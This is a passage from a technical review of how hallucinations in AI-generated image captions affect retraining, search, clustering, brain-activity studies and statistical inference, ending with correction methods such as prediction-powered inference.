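| CapsFusion | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 |
| FuseCap | 3.2 → 4.8 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.5 → 3.4 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 |

Gender error and LIC, like hallucination, rose most with human captions, and LIC fell for the model trained on ShareGPT4V's captions. Recall disparity, however, rose by 6.4 points with FuseCap and 5.6 with ShareGPT4V, but by only 0.8 with human captions. Random variation can inflate this measure, especially in a smaller set of images such as COCO's validation set, but it should have done so for the human captions too. This contrast is the study's best evidence that enriched captions can amplify a bias, although it concerns real objects the captions omit rather than objects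 they invent. An analyst who used such captions to compare what men and women carry could find a difference that comes partly from the captioner.

### Repeated rounds of training

A trained captioner often writes the training captions for the next one. If each new captioner copied all the earlier invented details and added its own to 4.7% of captions, as in the calculation above, the share of captions with an invented detail would reach 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, after ten rounds. If accurate human captions made up half the training data in every round, the share would level off at about 9%. The actual share depends on whether anything in training corrects the errors.

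Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *VILA²*, had a model recaption its own training images, trained a new model from scratch on the result, and repeated this for four rounds. They showed 11 people pairs of captions for 200 images and asked them to choose the one with fewer hallucinations, without knowing which round it came from. Captions from later rounds won 71.6% of comparisons with the original web text, 54.6% with the first round, 55.6% with the second and 48.3% with the third. If each figure comes from about 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven points, so the improvement after the first round is uncertain, but the comparisons show no sign that hallucination increased.

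Every round of their method brought in outside information, because the new models also trained on separate instruction data and on the original captions alongside the generated ones. When the researchers used generated captions alone in the first round, accuracy on POPE, a yes-or-no test of which objects are present, fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. With the original text added, it was 85.0%. The original text can also preserve names. In one example, the web caption names Boris Johnson riding on the street, while the first generated caption describes a man in a suit and adds a nonexistent basket to his bicycle. The third-round caption no longer mentions the basket but still omits his name.

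Results are much worse when generated text completely replaces the original. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Each later generation was trained on the same real X-rays, but only with reports written by the previous generation. After four generations, the vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94, and fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. Detection of critical findings fell from 80% to 8%.

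The hallucination rate, however, stayed at about 20%. The damage came from reports that missed disease. The rate of false reassurance (reports of no acute findings for X-rays that showed serious disease) rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. He and colleagues treat this as omission, but leaving a collapsed lung out of a report differs from calling the X-ray normal. Calling it normal contradicts the image, which makes it a hallucination by the definition used for captions. The stable 20% rate therefore covers only invented disease.

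The paper also gives conflicting figures for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In one passage, detection fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the model came to report the condition in 95.2% of all images while also calling 95.2% of them normal. If the second passage were right, the rate of invented findings could hardly have stayed near 20%. A program that counted "no pneumothorax" as a detection could produce the second result, but the paper doesn't give this explanation.

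Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, ran ten generations with BLIP2 as the captioner and Stable Diffusion as the generator. Model collapse is the decline that can follow when models train repeatedly on generated data. It usually reduces vocabulary in text-only models, but BLIP2's vocabulary grew while its grammar broke down. The CLIP similarity between its captions and the images rose until the third generation and then fell.

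The early rise doesn't show that the captions became more accurate, because CLIP is poor at detecting added objects and the researchers didn't count invented details. Overfitting probably caused part of the decline, because the experiment used 1,000 images and its stated settings imply about 32 passes through them in every generation.

The study also compared ways of combining the two models. The table shows BLEU-4 and FID scores after ten generations. BLEU-4 scores captions from 0 to 1 by how much their word sequences overlap with those in human captions, and FID scores the generated images.

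| Training method | Captions (BLEU-4, higher is better) | Images (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Each model retrained on its own output | 0.017 | 253 |
| The other model, kept unchanged, supplies new captions or images | 0.032 | 223 |
| Both models retrained on each other's output | 0.009 | 313 |

Retraining the generator and captioner together gave the worst results. Hu and colleagues argue that an unchanged model trained on human data acts as an anchor, while two changing models reinforce each other's errors. The difference is clearer for images than for captions, where the first two scores have overlapping error ranges. A later review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), similarly warns that when captioners and generators train in a loop, the loss of rare content in either one spreads and grows.

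A bias can also build up even when the captions don't introduce it. Hu and colleagues removed gendered examples from the data before retraining the image generator on its own output. Over ten generations, its pictures of people in various occupations still shifted toward women, including in occupations where it already drew mostly women. The images also became more saturated. When the researchers reduced the saturation after each generation, the gender balance moved back toward its starting point for most occupations.

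Keeping the original data is the best-supported way to prevent a runaway decline. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which adding generated data to the original data, instead of replacing it, kept later models' errors within a bound. Even when the total error is bounded, a captioner can repeat the same invented detail, such as a man in the background of a kitchen, in every round if the original captions are too short to contradict it.

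## Search, clustering and brain studies that use captions as data

Researchers also use captions in place of images, without training a model to write captions or match them to images. A program searches the captions, sorts them into groups or uses them to predict a measurement. An invented detail can put the wrong picture in the search results, give a group a false description, or even improve a prediction.

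### Searching a lifelog

A lifelog is a record of someone's days, often a stream of pictures from a wearable camera. In *Visual Lifelog Retrieval through Captioning-Enhanced Interpretation*, Shih, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched about 63,000 such pictures, taken by one person's camera over 29 days. In the simplest version of their system, a captioner writes 20 to 40 words about what the wearer seems to be doing in each picture. A text embedder converts the captions and the user's query into vectors, and the system returns the ten pictures whose captions are closest to the query.

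The test consisted of ten searches, scored by the average share of correct pictures among the top ten results. The best of four CLIP-type encoders, which embed the pictures directly, scored 0.58. Captions from LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.71, and a combination of two other captioners scored 0.73. But the answer key was incomplete, so some correct pictures were counted as wrong. After Shih and colleagues corrected for this, the best encoder scored 0.71 and the best caption methods 0.78, a difference of seven pictures in 100. Six of the ten caption methods with corrected scores were below the best encoder. Captions can therefore work well for search despite their errors, but ten searches are too few to show that they work better than image embeddings.

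The researchers also recorded what caused the errors. The table lists the main causes for two image encoders and five captioning methods. A dash means the category doesn't apply.

| Method | Wrong activity | Mistaken object | Over-interpretation | Caption ranked badly | Error spread across a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (images) | 18 | 3 | – | – | – |
| DFN5B-CLIP (images) | 19 | 4 | – | – | – |
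| Idefics2 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 11 | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | – |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 13 | – |
| Video-LLaVA, one caption per eight pictures | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| LWM, one caption per eight pictures | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 64 |

The study labels only the "mistaken object" column as "hallucination", which makes hallucination look rare. But a caption that describes someone eating as cooking also contradicts the picture. If we also count wrong activities and over-interpretations, and exclude faults in the answer key, hallucination accounts for 12 of 19 errors for LLaVA-NeXT, 14 of 37 for Idefics2 and 12 of 34 for InternLM. This assumes that the wrong activity was in the caption and didn't arise when the embedder compared the caption with the query.

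The table can't show whether captioning models add false details more often than image encoders misrepresent images, because Shih and colleagues could read a caption to see what went wrong but had to guess why an encoder had returned a particular picture.

LLaVA-NeXT over-interpreted a hand holding a bag from a shop called Fresh Fish & Chips when it suggested that the person might be at the seaside. One of the ten searches was apparently for eating ice cream at the beach, and a false mention of the seaside moves a caption closer to that query. The word "might" does little to prevent this, as with "perhaps" in the girl's caption.

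Invented details do the most harm in searches for rare events. The ice cream search had 16 correct pictures. Suppose a captioner correctly describes all 16 but also adds the same scene to 0.1% of the other captions. That makes 63 false matches, so only 20% of the matching captions are right. For an activity with 1,000 correct pictures, the same rate of invention would leave about 94% right. A captioner that seems accurate on ordinary days can therefore work poorly for finding rare events.

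### One caption for several pictures

Shih and colleagues also tried giving eight consecutive pictures a single caption, so that the captioner could use the context. An error then does more harm, because one false caption can fill eight of the top ten places. With one of the two text embedders, LWM scored 0 on seven searches, 1.0 on two and 0.9 on the other.

A group caption can also be true of some pictures and false of others. One described a person with an ice cream cone on a beach at 18:14, but the group included a picture of a convenience store at 18:15. The store's own caption ranked 2,828th in the ice cream search. When the system averaged its score with the group caption's, the store rose to 4th. The same averaging raised a correct picture from 4,978th to 9th, because its own caption mentioned the ice cream but not the beach. With this combination of captioners, 41 correct pictures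 and 22 incorrect ones entered the top ten this way.

The researchers then had GPT-4o choose the best ten captions from the first 100 that the embedder returned. This raised the score for one set of captions from 0.58 to 0.66. A stronger language model can reject a caption about driving when the query is about riding a bus, but it can't detect an invented bus from the captions alone. A person who looks at the returned pictures can see the error, which makes search one of the safer uses of captions, though it is harder to notice pictures that are missing from the results because of a false caption.

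### Sorting a collection into groups

Captions can also help someone explore a collection without knowing what to search for. In *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built X-Cluster, a system that chooses its own criteria for grouping images. A captioner describes every image, and a language model reads the captions and proposes criteria such as activity, location or mood. For each criterion, the system then extracts a description of each relevant image, names the groups and assigns the images to them. For location, it can produce broad groups such as "Outdoor" and narrow ones such as "Tennis Court".

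An invented detail can affect both stages. If a captioner habitually calls rooms cozy, the language model may propose mood as a criterion because of the captioner's style. Asking the captioner about a criterion can then prompt more inventions. One of the test collections sorts COCO photographs into six times of day, but a photograph of a windowless kitchen may contain no evidence of the time. A captioner that must answer will probably give a typical time, and the system will put the photograph in a group labeled "Afternoon" without marking the label as a guess.

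Liu and colleagues also describe two ways to propose criteria without captions. One uses CLIP to give each image ten tags from a dictionary, and the other shows a model 64 images at a time in a grid. Running both alongside the caption-based method would be a useful check, since a criterion that comes only from the captions may reflect the captioning model's biases. Tagging also has a weakness, because CLIP must supply ten tags even for an image that contains only three things.

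The patterns X-Cluster finds can come from the images or from the captioner. Liu and colleagues used it to examine AI-generated portraits of people in various occupations, and found that DALL·E 3 tended to give CEOs short, dark hair. Hair is easy to see in a portrait, so this finding is probably sound. But if a captioner described anyone in a suit as having short hair, its stereotype would be wrongly attributed to the image generator. The system also linked "dramatic" colors and "intense" emotions to popular social media posts. These labels are partly matters of interpretation, so people would need to check them on both popular and unpopular posts without knowing which were which.

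### Topics in news footage

Lokmanoglu and Walter (2025), in *VisTopics*, used captions to find recurring subjects in 452 NBC News videos. They took one frame per second, removed near-duplicates, and had GPT-4o caption the remaining 6,928 frames for $10.88. They then applied latent Dirichlet allocation to the captions. This method uses word counts, not embeddings, to find sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts, and treats each set as a topic. This produced 35 topics, including police scenes, floods, courtrooms and political speeches.

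Before the analysis, Lokmanoglu and Walter dropped words that appeared in fewer than about ten captions. This removes many hallucinated objects that appear in only a few captions but keeps those that recur. For example, if GPT-4o added a microphone to 100 pictures of people in suits, "microphone" would stay and could help define a topic.

Two people checked the topics in two tests. In the first, they saw five images from one topic and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. Both were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. In the second, they matched an image to one of four topics and were right 86% and 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These results are good evidence that the topics group similar images, but the tests didn't measure whether the captions were true. The invented microphones could make a topic more coherent by making the captions of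 similar speakers more alike, but a count of microphones based on those captions would still be wrong.

The printed examples include a related problem that doesn't involve hallucination. One topic's leading words include "child", "baby" and "princess", and two of its three sample captions describe fruit purée, one for a picture of the package and the other for a recall notice. Both captions mention a news headline, visible on the screen, about children who fell ill, but neither frame shows a child. An analyst who used this topic to measure how often NBC shows children would count both frames. A caption with an invented child would cause the same error, and the analyst couldn't tell from the words alone which kind of mistake had occurred.

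The prompt also asked GPT-4o to name any politicians or celebrities it recognized. A wrong name could move a frame from one politician's topic to another's. The odd-one-out test might miss this error too, because images of different men in suits at podiums look similar. Anyone using the topics to compare coverage of two candidates should check the names separately.

### Describing the bias of a dataset

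Captions can also help explain how image collections differ. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) compared three collections used to train models: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. A network given the images identified their collection 82.0% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. A text embedder trained for the same task on LLaVA-1.5's captions was right 63.8% of the time with one-sentence captions and 66.1% with paragraphs.

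The captions therefore keep much of what distinguishes the collections, but the accuracy doesn't measure how much of the extra detail in the paragraphs is true. An invented detail can help identify a collection if the captioner adds it to one type of scene and that type is more common in one collection.

One sample caption suggests how this could happen. It describes a CC image of a bedroom with a bed, a desk, a television and a laptop, then adds that the room also includes "a dining table and chairs". The furniture may be there, but nearly every captioner in Rohrbach and colleagues' early study hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object. Zeng and colleagues ran a topic model on CC's captions, and the leading words of one topic were "room", "table", "chairs", "chair" and "dining". CC may well contain many dining rooms, but if LLaVA also adds dining tables to other rooms,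 the topic model will overstate the share of dining rooms in the collection.

The study's broad conclusions have better support because they don't depend only on captions. Zeng and colleagues also ran separate object-recognition models, which found more outdoor objects in YFCC and more household items and products in CC and DataComp. They also asked LLaVA whether images showed features such as outdoor scenes or white backgrounds. This check is less independent, since LLaVA had written the captions that suggested those features and may repeat its mistakes. They acknowledge that biases in the models they used could affect the results.

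### Predicting brain activity from captions

Brain researchers judge a caption by how well it predicts brain activity measured in someone who saw the image. Bavaresco and colleagues compared the five generated caption sets mentioned earlier with one human-written set from COCO. Eight people had viewed the 906 photographs, without captions, while doing a memory task in a scanner. The researchers studied regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places, and made a separate prediction for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue that the scanner measures as one unit.

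For each voxel, the researchers chose weights β to minimize

‖y − Zβ‖² + α‖β‖²,

where y is the voxel's responses, Z holds the caption embeddings after compression, and α sets a penalty that keeps the weights small. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the photographs, predicted the responses to the rest, and correlated the predictions with the measurements.

The study also compared the embeddings with the brain using representational similarity analysis, which fits no weights and tests whether pairs of photographs with similar caption embeddings also produce similar patterns of brain activity. The table gives the estimated scores for captions embedded with Qwen3, one of the two strongest text embedders tested.

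| Brain region | Prediction, COCO captions | Prediction, best generated set | Similarity, COCO captions | Similarity, best generated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.34 | 0.37 (Qwen2.5-VL) | 0.20 | 0.24 (Molmo) |
| Faces | 0.29 | 0.31 (Pixtral) | 0.12 | 0.17 (Molmo) |
| Places | 0.32 | 0.36 (Molmo) | 0.14 | No significant gain reported |

Generated captions predicted brain activity better than single COCO captions in all three regions. The best sets averaged 28 to 37 words, against 11 for COCO, so they had room for more true detail. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that fluency also helped, because captions from the model Phi-4 were as short as the human ones and still did slightly better. They measured fluency by how predictable the text was to a language model. This doesn't measure accuracy, since a plausible invented detail can be very predictable.

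The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the human captions. COCO has five for each photograph, and the main analysis used only one of them, chosen at random. When the researchers averaged the embeddings of all five, the human captions predicted brain activity about as well as the generated ones. Averaging reduces the effect of one person's odd wording or missed object.

Bavaresco and colleagues name hallucination as a possible source of noise in generated captions, though they write that it "did not seem to be severe" in their study. They inspected captions manually and found them mostly correct, with minor mistakes such as wrong counts and some hallucinations. They had asked for at most two sentences per caption, which probably limited such errors. But they didn't measure a hallucination rate, so the study can't show whether captions with more hallucinations predicted brain activity less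 well. They call for systematic tests of hallucination's effects.

### Why good predictions don't prove that captions are faithful

A mostly true caption can predict brain responses well. If the caption of the girl at the table correctly describes a child, food and a table, it may predict the brain's response to her photograph fairly well even with an invented man on the couch. The highest estimated correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of the variation in a voxel's responses. Scanner noise accounts for part of the rest, but enough is left unexplained that a caption could still be wrong about details.

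A hallucinated object that suits the scene can even improve the prediction of brain responses. Suppose a brain region responds more to kitchens than to gardens, whatever objects they contain. We have 1,000 photographs of each, and forks are visible in 100 of the kitchens and none of the gardens. If captions mention forks only where they are visible, the correlation between mentioning a fork and showing a kitchen is 0.23. If the captioner also adds forks to 400 other kitchens, 80% of its mentions of forks are false, but the correlation rises to 0.58 because the word now appears in half of the kitchen captions and still in none of the garden captions.

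Testing on new photographs doesn't expose this error, since the captioner will mention false forks in the new kitchens too. The false forks would help less if the captions included the word "kitchen", because the regression could use that word instead. Invented details are therefore most likely to improve predictions when they indicate something true that the caption leaves out.

False details should also affect the two methods in Bavaresco and colleagues' study differently. The regression can give little weight to parts of the embedding that don't help. Similarity analysis uses the whole embedding, so a false detail shared by two captions can make their photographs look more alike than they are. In the place regions, four of the five generated sets had significantly lower similarity scores than COCO's captions with the Qwen3 embedder, although generated captions did better in the regression.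 This pattern appeared only with Qwen3, so something particular to that embedder is a more likely cause than shared false details, which should have affected the other embedders too.

### Captions for single voxels

*LaVCa* (Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi, 2025) uses captions to describe what each voxel responds to. The method first learns to predict the voxel's activity from CLIP embeddings of images. It then searches 1.7 million other images for the 50 it predicts will activate the voxel most. A captioner describes these images, GPT-4o extracts five keywords common to the captions, and another program builds a sentence from them. One such sentence describes food packaging with a smiling person and a cartoon character.

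The researchers tested each voxel's sentence by measuring how similar its embedding was to those of human captions for photographs that people had seen in the scanner. They then checked whether the voxel had responded more to photographs whose captions were more similar to the sentence. The average rank correlation for the first of four participants was 0.246, compared with 0.207 for an earlier method. Shuffling the sentences among voxels reduced the correlation from 0.246 to 0.007, so the sentences contain information about what the voxels respond to.

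The choice of captioner made little difference. When Matsuyama and colleagues replaced MiniCPM-V with BLIP, an older and less accurate captioner, the score for the first participant fell from 0.246 to 0.242, and the scores for the others fell by 0.002 to 0.004. One reason is that GPT-4o looks for themes shared by 50 captions, which removes most invented details that appear in only one caption. A detail invented in several captions could remain, especially if it fits the scenes that the voxel responds to most. The comparison doesn't test hallucination directly, because the study didn't count false details and a weaker captioner may omit more without inventing more.

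The sentence-building program can also insert words that weren't among the keywords, and it chooses them mainly by how well they match the voxel's weights. The final sentence can therefore contain a word that appears in none of the 50 image captions. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the voxel, but it means a good score doesn't show that the original captions were accurate.

It also affects the study's conclusion that single voxels respond to several concepts. The method prompts GPT-4o for five distinct concepts and joins them into a sentence, so the method itself is partly responsible for the sentence containing several concepts. Five keywords predicted activity better than one, but only slightly (0.246 versus 0.237) when both versions used the sentence-building program.

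Shuffling sentences among voxels in the same region is a better test of how much the specific details matter. In one place region, the average score fell from 0.213 to 0.151, so a sentence for a different voxel still did about 70% as well. Much of the prediction there apparently comes from content the whole region shares, such as rooms and streets. In a face region, the score fell from 0.095 to 0.028, which is stronger evidence that the details matter.

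### When a generator fills in the picture

Matsuyama and colleagues ran a second test in which an image generator drew a picture from each voxel's sentence. They used CLIP to compare these pictures with the photographs from the scanning sessions. The generator has to supply everything the sentence leaves out, such as the lighting, the furniture and the angle of view. The test is useful for comparing two methods that share a generator, but the details in the pictures aren't evidence of what the voxel represents.

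The same problem is more serious in decoding studies, which try to reconstruct what a person saw from their brain activity. If the scans show only that someone was looking at an indoor meal, a good image generator can still produce a convincing kitchen with a table, plates and forks. Many of these objects will match the original photograph because they are common at meals, even though the scans contained no information about them. The generator's learned associations have the same effect as a captioner's language prior, and the realism of the image makes the missing information harder to notice.

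One check is to give the generator brain data from a different photograph of the same type of scene. If the picture it generates resembles the original photograph just as well, the brain data contributed only the type of scene. Another check is to test on scenes unlike any in the training data, such as a meal in a swimming pool, where typical details would be wrong.

### An experiment with known errors

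Brain studies could also use the test proposed earlier for image-text encoders, which replaces a known share of the details in accurate captions with false ones. Researchers could have people write or correct a detailed caption for each of Bavaresco and colleagues' 906 photographs, then make versions with, for example, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the details replaced. They would use the same scans, embedder and split between training and test photographs throughout.

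Besides comparing scattered invented details with repeated ones, the researchers should test invented details that suit the scene, such as forks in kitchens. Each replacement also removes a true detail, so they would need a control that deletes the same details without adding anything. Comparing the captions with replacements to this control would separate the effect of false content from the effect of omission.

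If the kitchen example is typical, invented details unrelated to the scene should lower the prediction scores, while invented details that fit the scene should lower them less and might even raise them. If the scores did rise, that would be direct evidence that brain prediction can't be used to test caption accuracy.

A more specific test could use photographs without people. The researchers would add a person to half of the captions at random and predict the activity of a face region from each version. The false person should raise the predicted activity, but the measured activity can't change, because the participants saw the photographs, not the captions. The difference between the two predictions would show how much one invented person affects the model's output. An average over all 906 photographs could hide that difference, particularly if most captions that mention a person are right.

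## How caption errors bias statistical results, and how to correct them

Captions that are right about most photographs can still produce a false finding. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of both indoor and outdoor photographs, and an analyst uses captions to test whether they are more common outdoors. The captioner mentions 95% of the real dogs in both settings. Among photographs without a dog, it falsely mentions one in 5% of those taken indoors and 15% of those taken outdoors. The table shows the result for 1,000 photographs of each kind.

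| | Indoor | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a dog | 100 | 100 |
| Real dogs mentioned | 95 | 95 |
| Dogs invented | 45 | 135 |
| Captions that mention a dog | 140 | 230 |

The captions mention dogs in 14% of indoor photographs and 23% of outdoor ones, and they are right about whether a dog is present 90.5% of the time. The nine-point difference would be highly significant in a standard test, even if caption errors caused it. Collecting more captions would make the analyst more certain of the difference without correcting those errors.

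Anyone who knows the error rates can recover the truth. The reported share is the real dogs mentioned plus the invented ones, so

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate),

where sensitivity is the share of real dogs that the captions mention, and the false-positive rate is the share of dogless photographs that get an invented dog. Indoors this gives (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), and outdoors (0.23 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15). Both equal 10%.

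The formula needs a separate false-positive rate for each setting. Using the average rate of 10% for both would give corrected shares of 4.7% and 15.3%, and the false difference would grow to 10.6 points. A published hallucination rate can't be used in the formula, because it is usually the number of invented objects divided by the number of objects mentioned, while the formula needs it divided by the number of photographs without the object. In this example, the invented share of dogs mentioned is 32% indoors and 59% outdoors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers who plan to compare subgroups to sample each of them when they check labels by hand.

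### Weakened, invented and reversed effects

Caption errors also bias regressions. Suppose photographs with dogs get ten more likes on average, and the captioner invents dogs at the same 5% rate everywhere. A dog is present in 68% of the photographs whose captions mention one and in 0.6% of the others. The difference is only 67 percentage points, so the estimated effect in a regression on the captions is 6.7 extra likes instead of ten.

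Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. Errors in a single predictor usually cause it when they are independent of everything else in the analysis. The effect is large here because dogs are rare. If half the photographs contained dogs, the same error rates would reduce the estimate by only 10%.

Differential error can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose the earlier captioner, which invents dogs in 5% of dogless indoor photographs and 15% of dogless outdoor ones, is used on a collection with equal numbers of indoor and outdoor photographs. Outdoor photographs get 20 more likes than indoor ones, and a dog now lowers a photograph's likes by two. Because of the invented dogs, outdoor photographs make up 62% of those with a dog in the caption but 47% of the rest. That imbalance adds three likes to the apparent effect of dogs. The real effect, weakened by the false mentions,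 subtracts one. The regression estimate is therefore a gain of two likes, when the true effect is a loss of two. If dogs had no effect, the estimate would be a gain of three.

Including the setting in the regression would remove the reversal and give an estimate of about −1, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. This works only if the analyst has recorded whatever causes the errors.

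Details invented from the language prior suit the scene, like the men added to kitchens. Analysts often compare scenes, or groups that appear in different scenes, so these errors tend to be differential, meaning that their rates differ between the things being compared.

### Evidence from text annotation

The best evidence on how often such errors change conclusions comes from the studies below, in which language models classified or scored existing texts rather than captioning images. Their error rates don't apply to captions, but a biased label affects a regression in the same way whether it describes a text or a photograph.

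Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, used a simulation to show that an annotator's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of how much its errors bias an estimate. They created 10,000 patient records in which a drug's true effect on an adverse event was 1.0. An annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were right about 94% of the time, but their error rates differed between treated and untreated patients. One missed 25% of events among treated patients and 1% among untreated patients, which lowered the estimate to 0.37. The other missed 3% among treated patients and 30% among untreated patients, which raised it to 1.43. These annotators missed real events, but inventing events at different rates in the two groups also biases the estimate.

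They then repeated two published analyses, replacing the human coders with each of eight language models in turn. In the first, a trial of a literacy program, human scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate. The second study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Human labels suggested that it does, but labels from two of the models gave the opposite result. The human labels came from crowdworkers, who also make mistakes, so either result could be the wrong one.

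In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on a much larger scale. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 annotation tasks and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with human labels and another with a model's labels, and compared which results were significant at the 5% level.

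When the human labels showed no significant difference, uncorrected analyses of model labels showed one 30% to 38% of the time, far above the nominal 5%. The comparison with 5% isn't exact, because a human-labeled sample can itself miss a real difference. But completely random labels gave false positives only about 8% of the time. Random errors mostly hide effects, so the much higher rate for the models suggests that many of their errors were differential. Even with the best models' labels, the analyses missed about a third of the differences that the human labels showed.

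More capable models led to fewer wrong conclusions. The strongest one tested was GPT-4o, so current models may do better. But on one task, some combinations of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions about half the time despite scoring 93% on a standard accuracy measure.

Researchers can also get the result they want by choosing the model or prompt that produces it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, similarly found that small design changes, such as a different model or prompt wording, could shift annotation results by 12 to 85 percentage points. An analyst who uses captions should therefore choose the captioner and prompt before seeing the results, then also report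 the results from other captioners and prompts.

### Prediction-powered inference

The most reliable corrections use a gold sample, a subset of captions that people have checked. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, explain that a well-designed gold sample allows valid conclusions even when the machine-made labels are arbitrarily biased, because the analyst measures the errors instead of making assumptions about them.

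Prediction-powered inference is a general method for doing this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate for an average:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ].

In the dog example, f is 1 if a caption mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum covers N unchecked photographs. The second sum covers n checked ones, for which Yᵢ is 1 if a person saw a dog and 0 otherwise. The second term, called the rectifier, measures how much the captions overstate the share of photographs that show a dog.

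Suppose 23% of 10,000 unchecked outdoor captions mention a dog. People then check 400 other outdoor photographs, chosen at random, and find a dog in 40 of them. The captions mention a dog for 92 of those 400 photographs, correctly for 38 and wrongly for 54. The captions therefore overstate the count by 52 in 400, or 13 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unchecked photographs is 23% − 13%, or 10%.

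The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N) on either side of the estimate, where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the captions' errors and σ²_f is the variance of the caption labels. The table compares the possible estimates, with 400 checked and 10,000 unchecked photographs in each setting.

| Estimate | Indoor | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Captions alone | 14% ± 0.7 | 23% ± 0.8 |
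| Checked photographs alone | 10% ± 2.9 | 10% ± 2.9 |
| Prediction-powered | 10% ± 2.3 | 10% ± 3.5 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 10% ± 1.9 | 10% ± 2.4 |

The captions alone give the narrowest intervals, but neither contains the true value. Prediction-powered inference corrects the bias in both settings. But outdoors, its interval is wider than the one from the checked photographs alone, because the captioner makes so many errors that correcting for them adds more noise than the extra captions remove.

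*PPI++* (2023) solves this with a number, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. A value of 0 uses only the checked data, and a value of 1 gives the original method. The best values in this example, about 0.65 indoors and 0.39 outdoors, give an estimated difference between the settings of zero, give or take 3.1 points. Without captions, people would have to check about 720 photographs of each kind, instead of 400, to get the same precision. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the size of the gold sample, which reduce to the classical ones when the predictions are uninformative.

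The basic method assumes that the checked and unchecked photographs come from the same population, so checking only recent photographs would not correct errors in an archive's older ones. The predictions must also be independent of the checked data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the predictor and to estimate the result makes the errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Someone who rewrites a captioning prompt until it performs well on the checked photographs risks the same problem, and should use a separate set to choose the prompt.

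Errors that several captioners share do no more harm here than other errors, provided people label the gold sample correctly. They do matter if another model labels the sample instead. Suppose a second model finds all 40 real dogs in the outdoor sample but also repeats half of the 54 invented ones. The rectifier would count only 25 excess dogs instead of 52, and the "corrected" estimate would be almost 17%. People who read the caption before seeing the photograph may make the same kind of mistake, so they should label the photograph first.

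### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), also combines machine labels with a gold sample, but it lets the analyst check some kinds of items at a higher rate than others. The analyst might check one in ten photographs whose captions mention a dog and one in fifty of the rest, since most of the errors are in the first group.

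The method has four steps. The analyst first assigns each photograph a known probability πᵢ of a human check and draws the sample accordingly. The second step is to train a model on the checked photographs to predict the human label from the caption and other data. Each photograph's prediction gᵢ comes from a model that was not trained on that photograph, a procedure known as cross-fitting. The third step replaces each label with

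Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 if a person checked the photograph and 0 otherwise. The last step is to run the regression on these new values.

Suppose a caption mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph, the model's prediction is 0.4, and people check 4% of such photographs. If nobody checks this one, its value stays at 0.4. If someone does, the value becomes 0.4 + 25 × (0 − 0.4), or −9.6. The average over many samples is 0.96 × 0.4 + 0.04 × (−9.6), or zero, which is the correct value, and the average would be correct even if the prediction were worse.

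This guarantee holds only if the sampling probabilities are known and all above zero. It fails if checkers skip dark or confusing photographs, which probably have the most hallucinations in their captions. As with prediction-powered inference, errors that captioners share cause bias only if they also appear in the gold labels.

The original version was for labels used as outcomes, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes a version for labels used as predictors, as in the example about likes. This version corrects each photograph's contribution to the equations that determine the regression coefficients, rather than the label itself.

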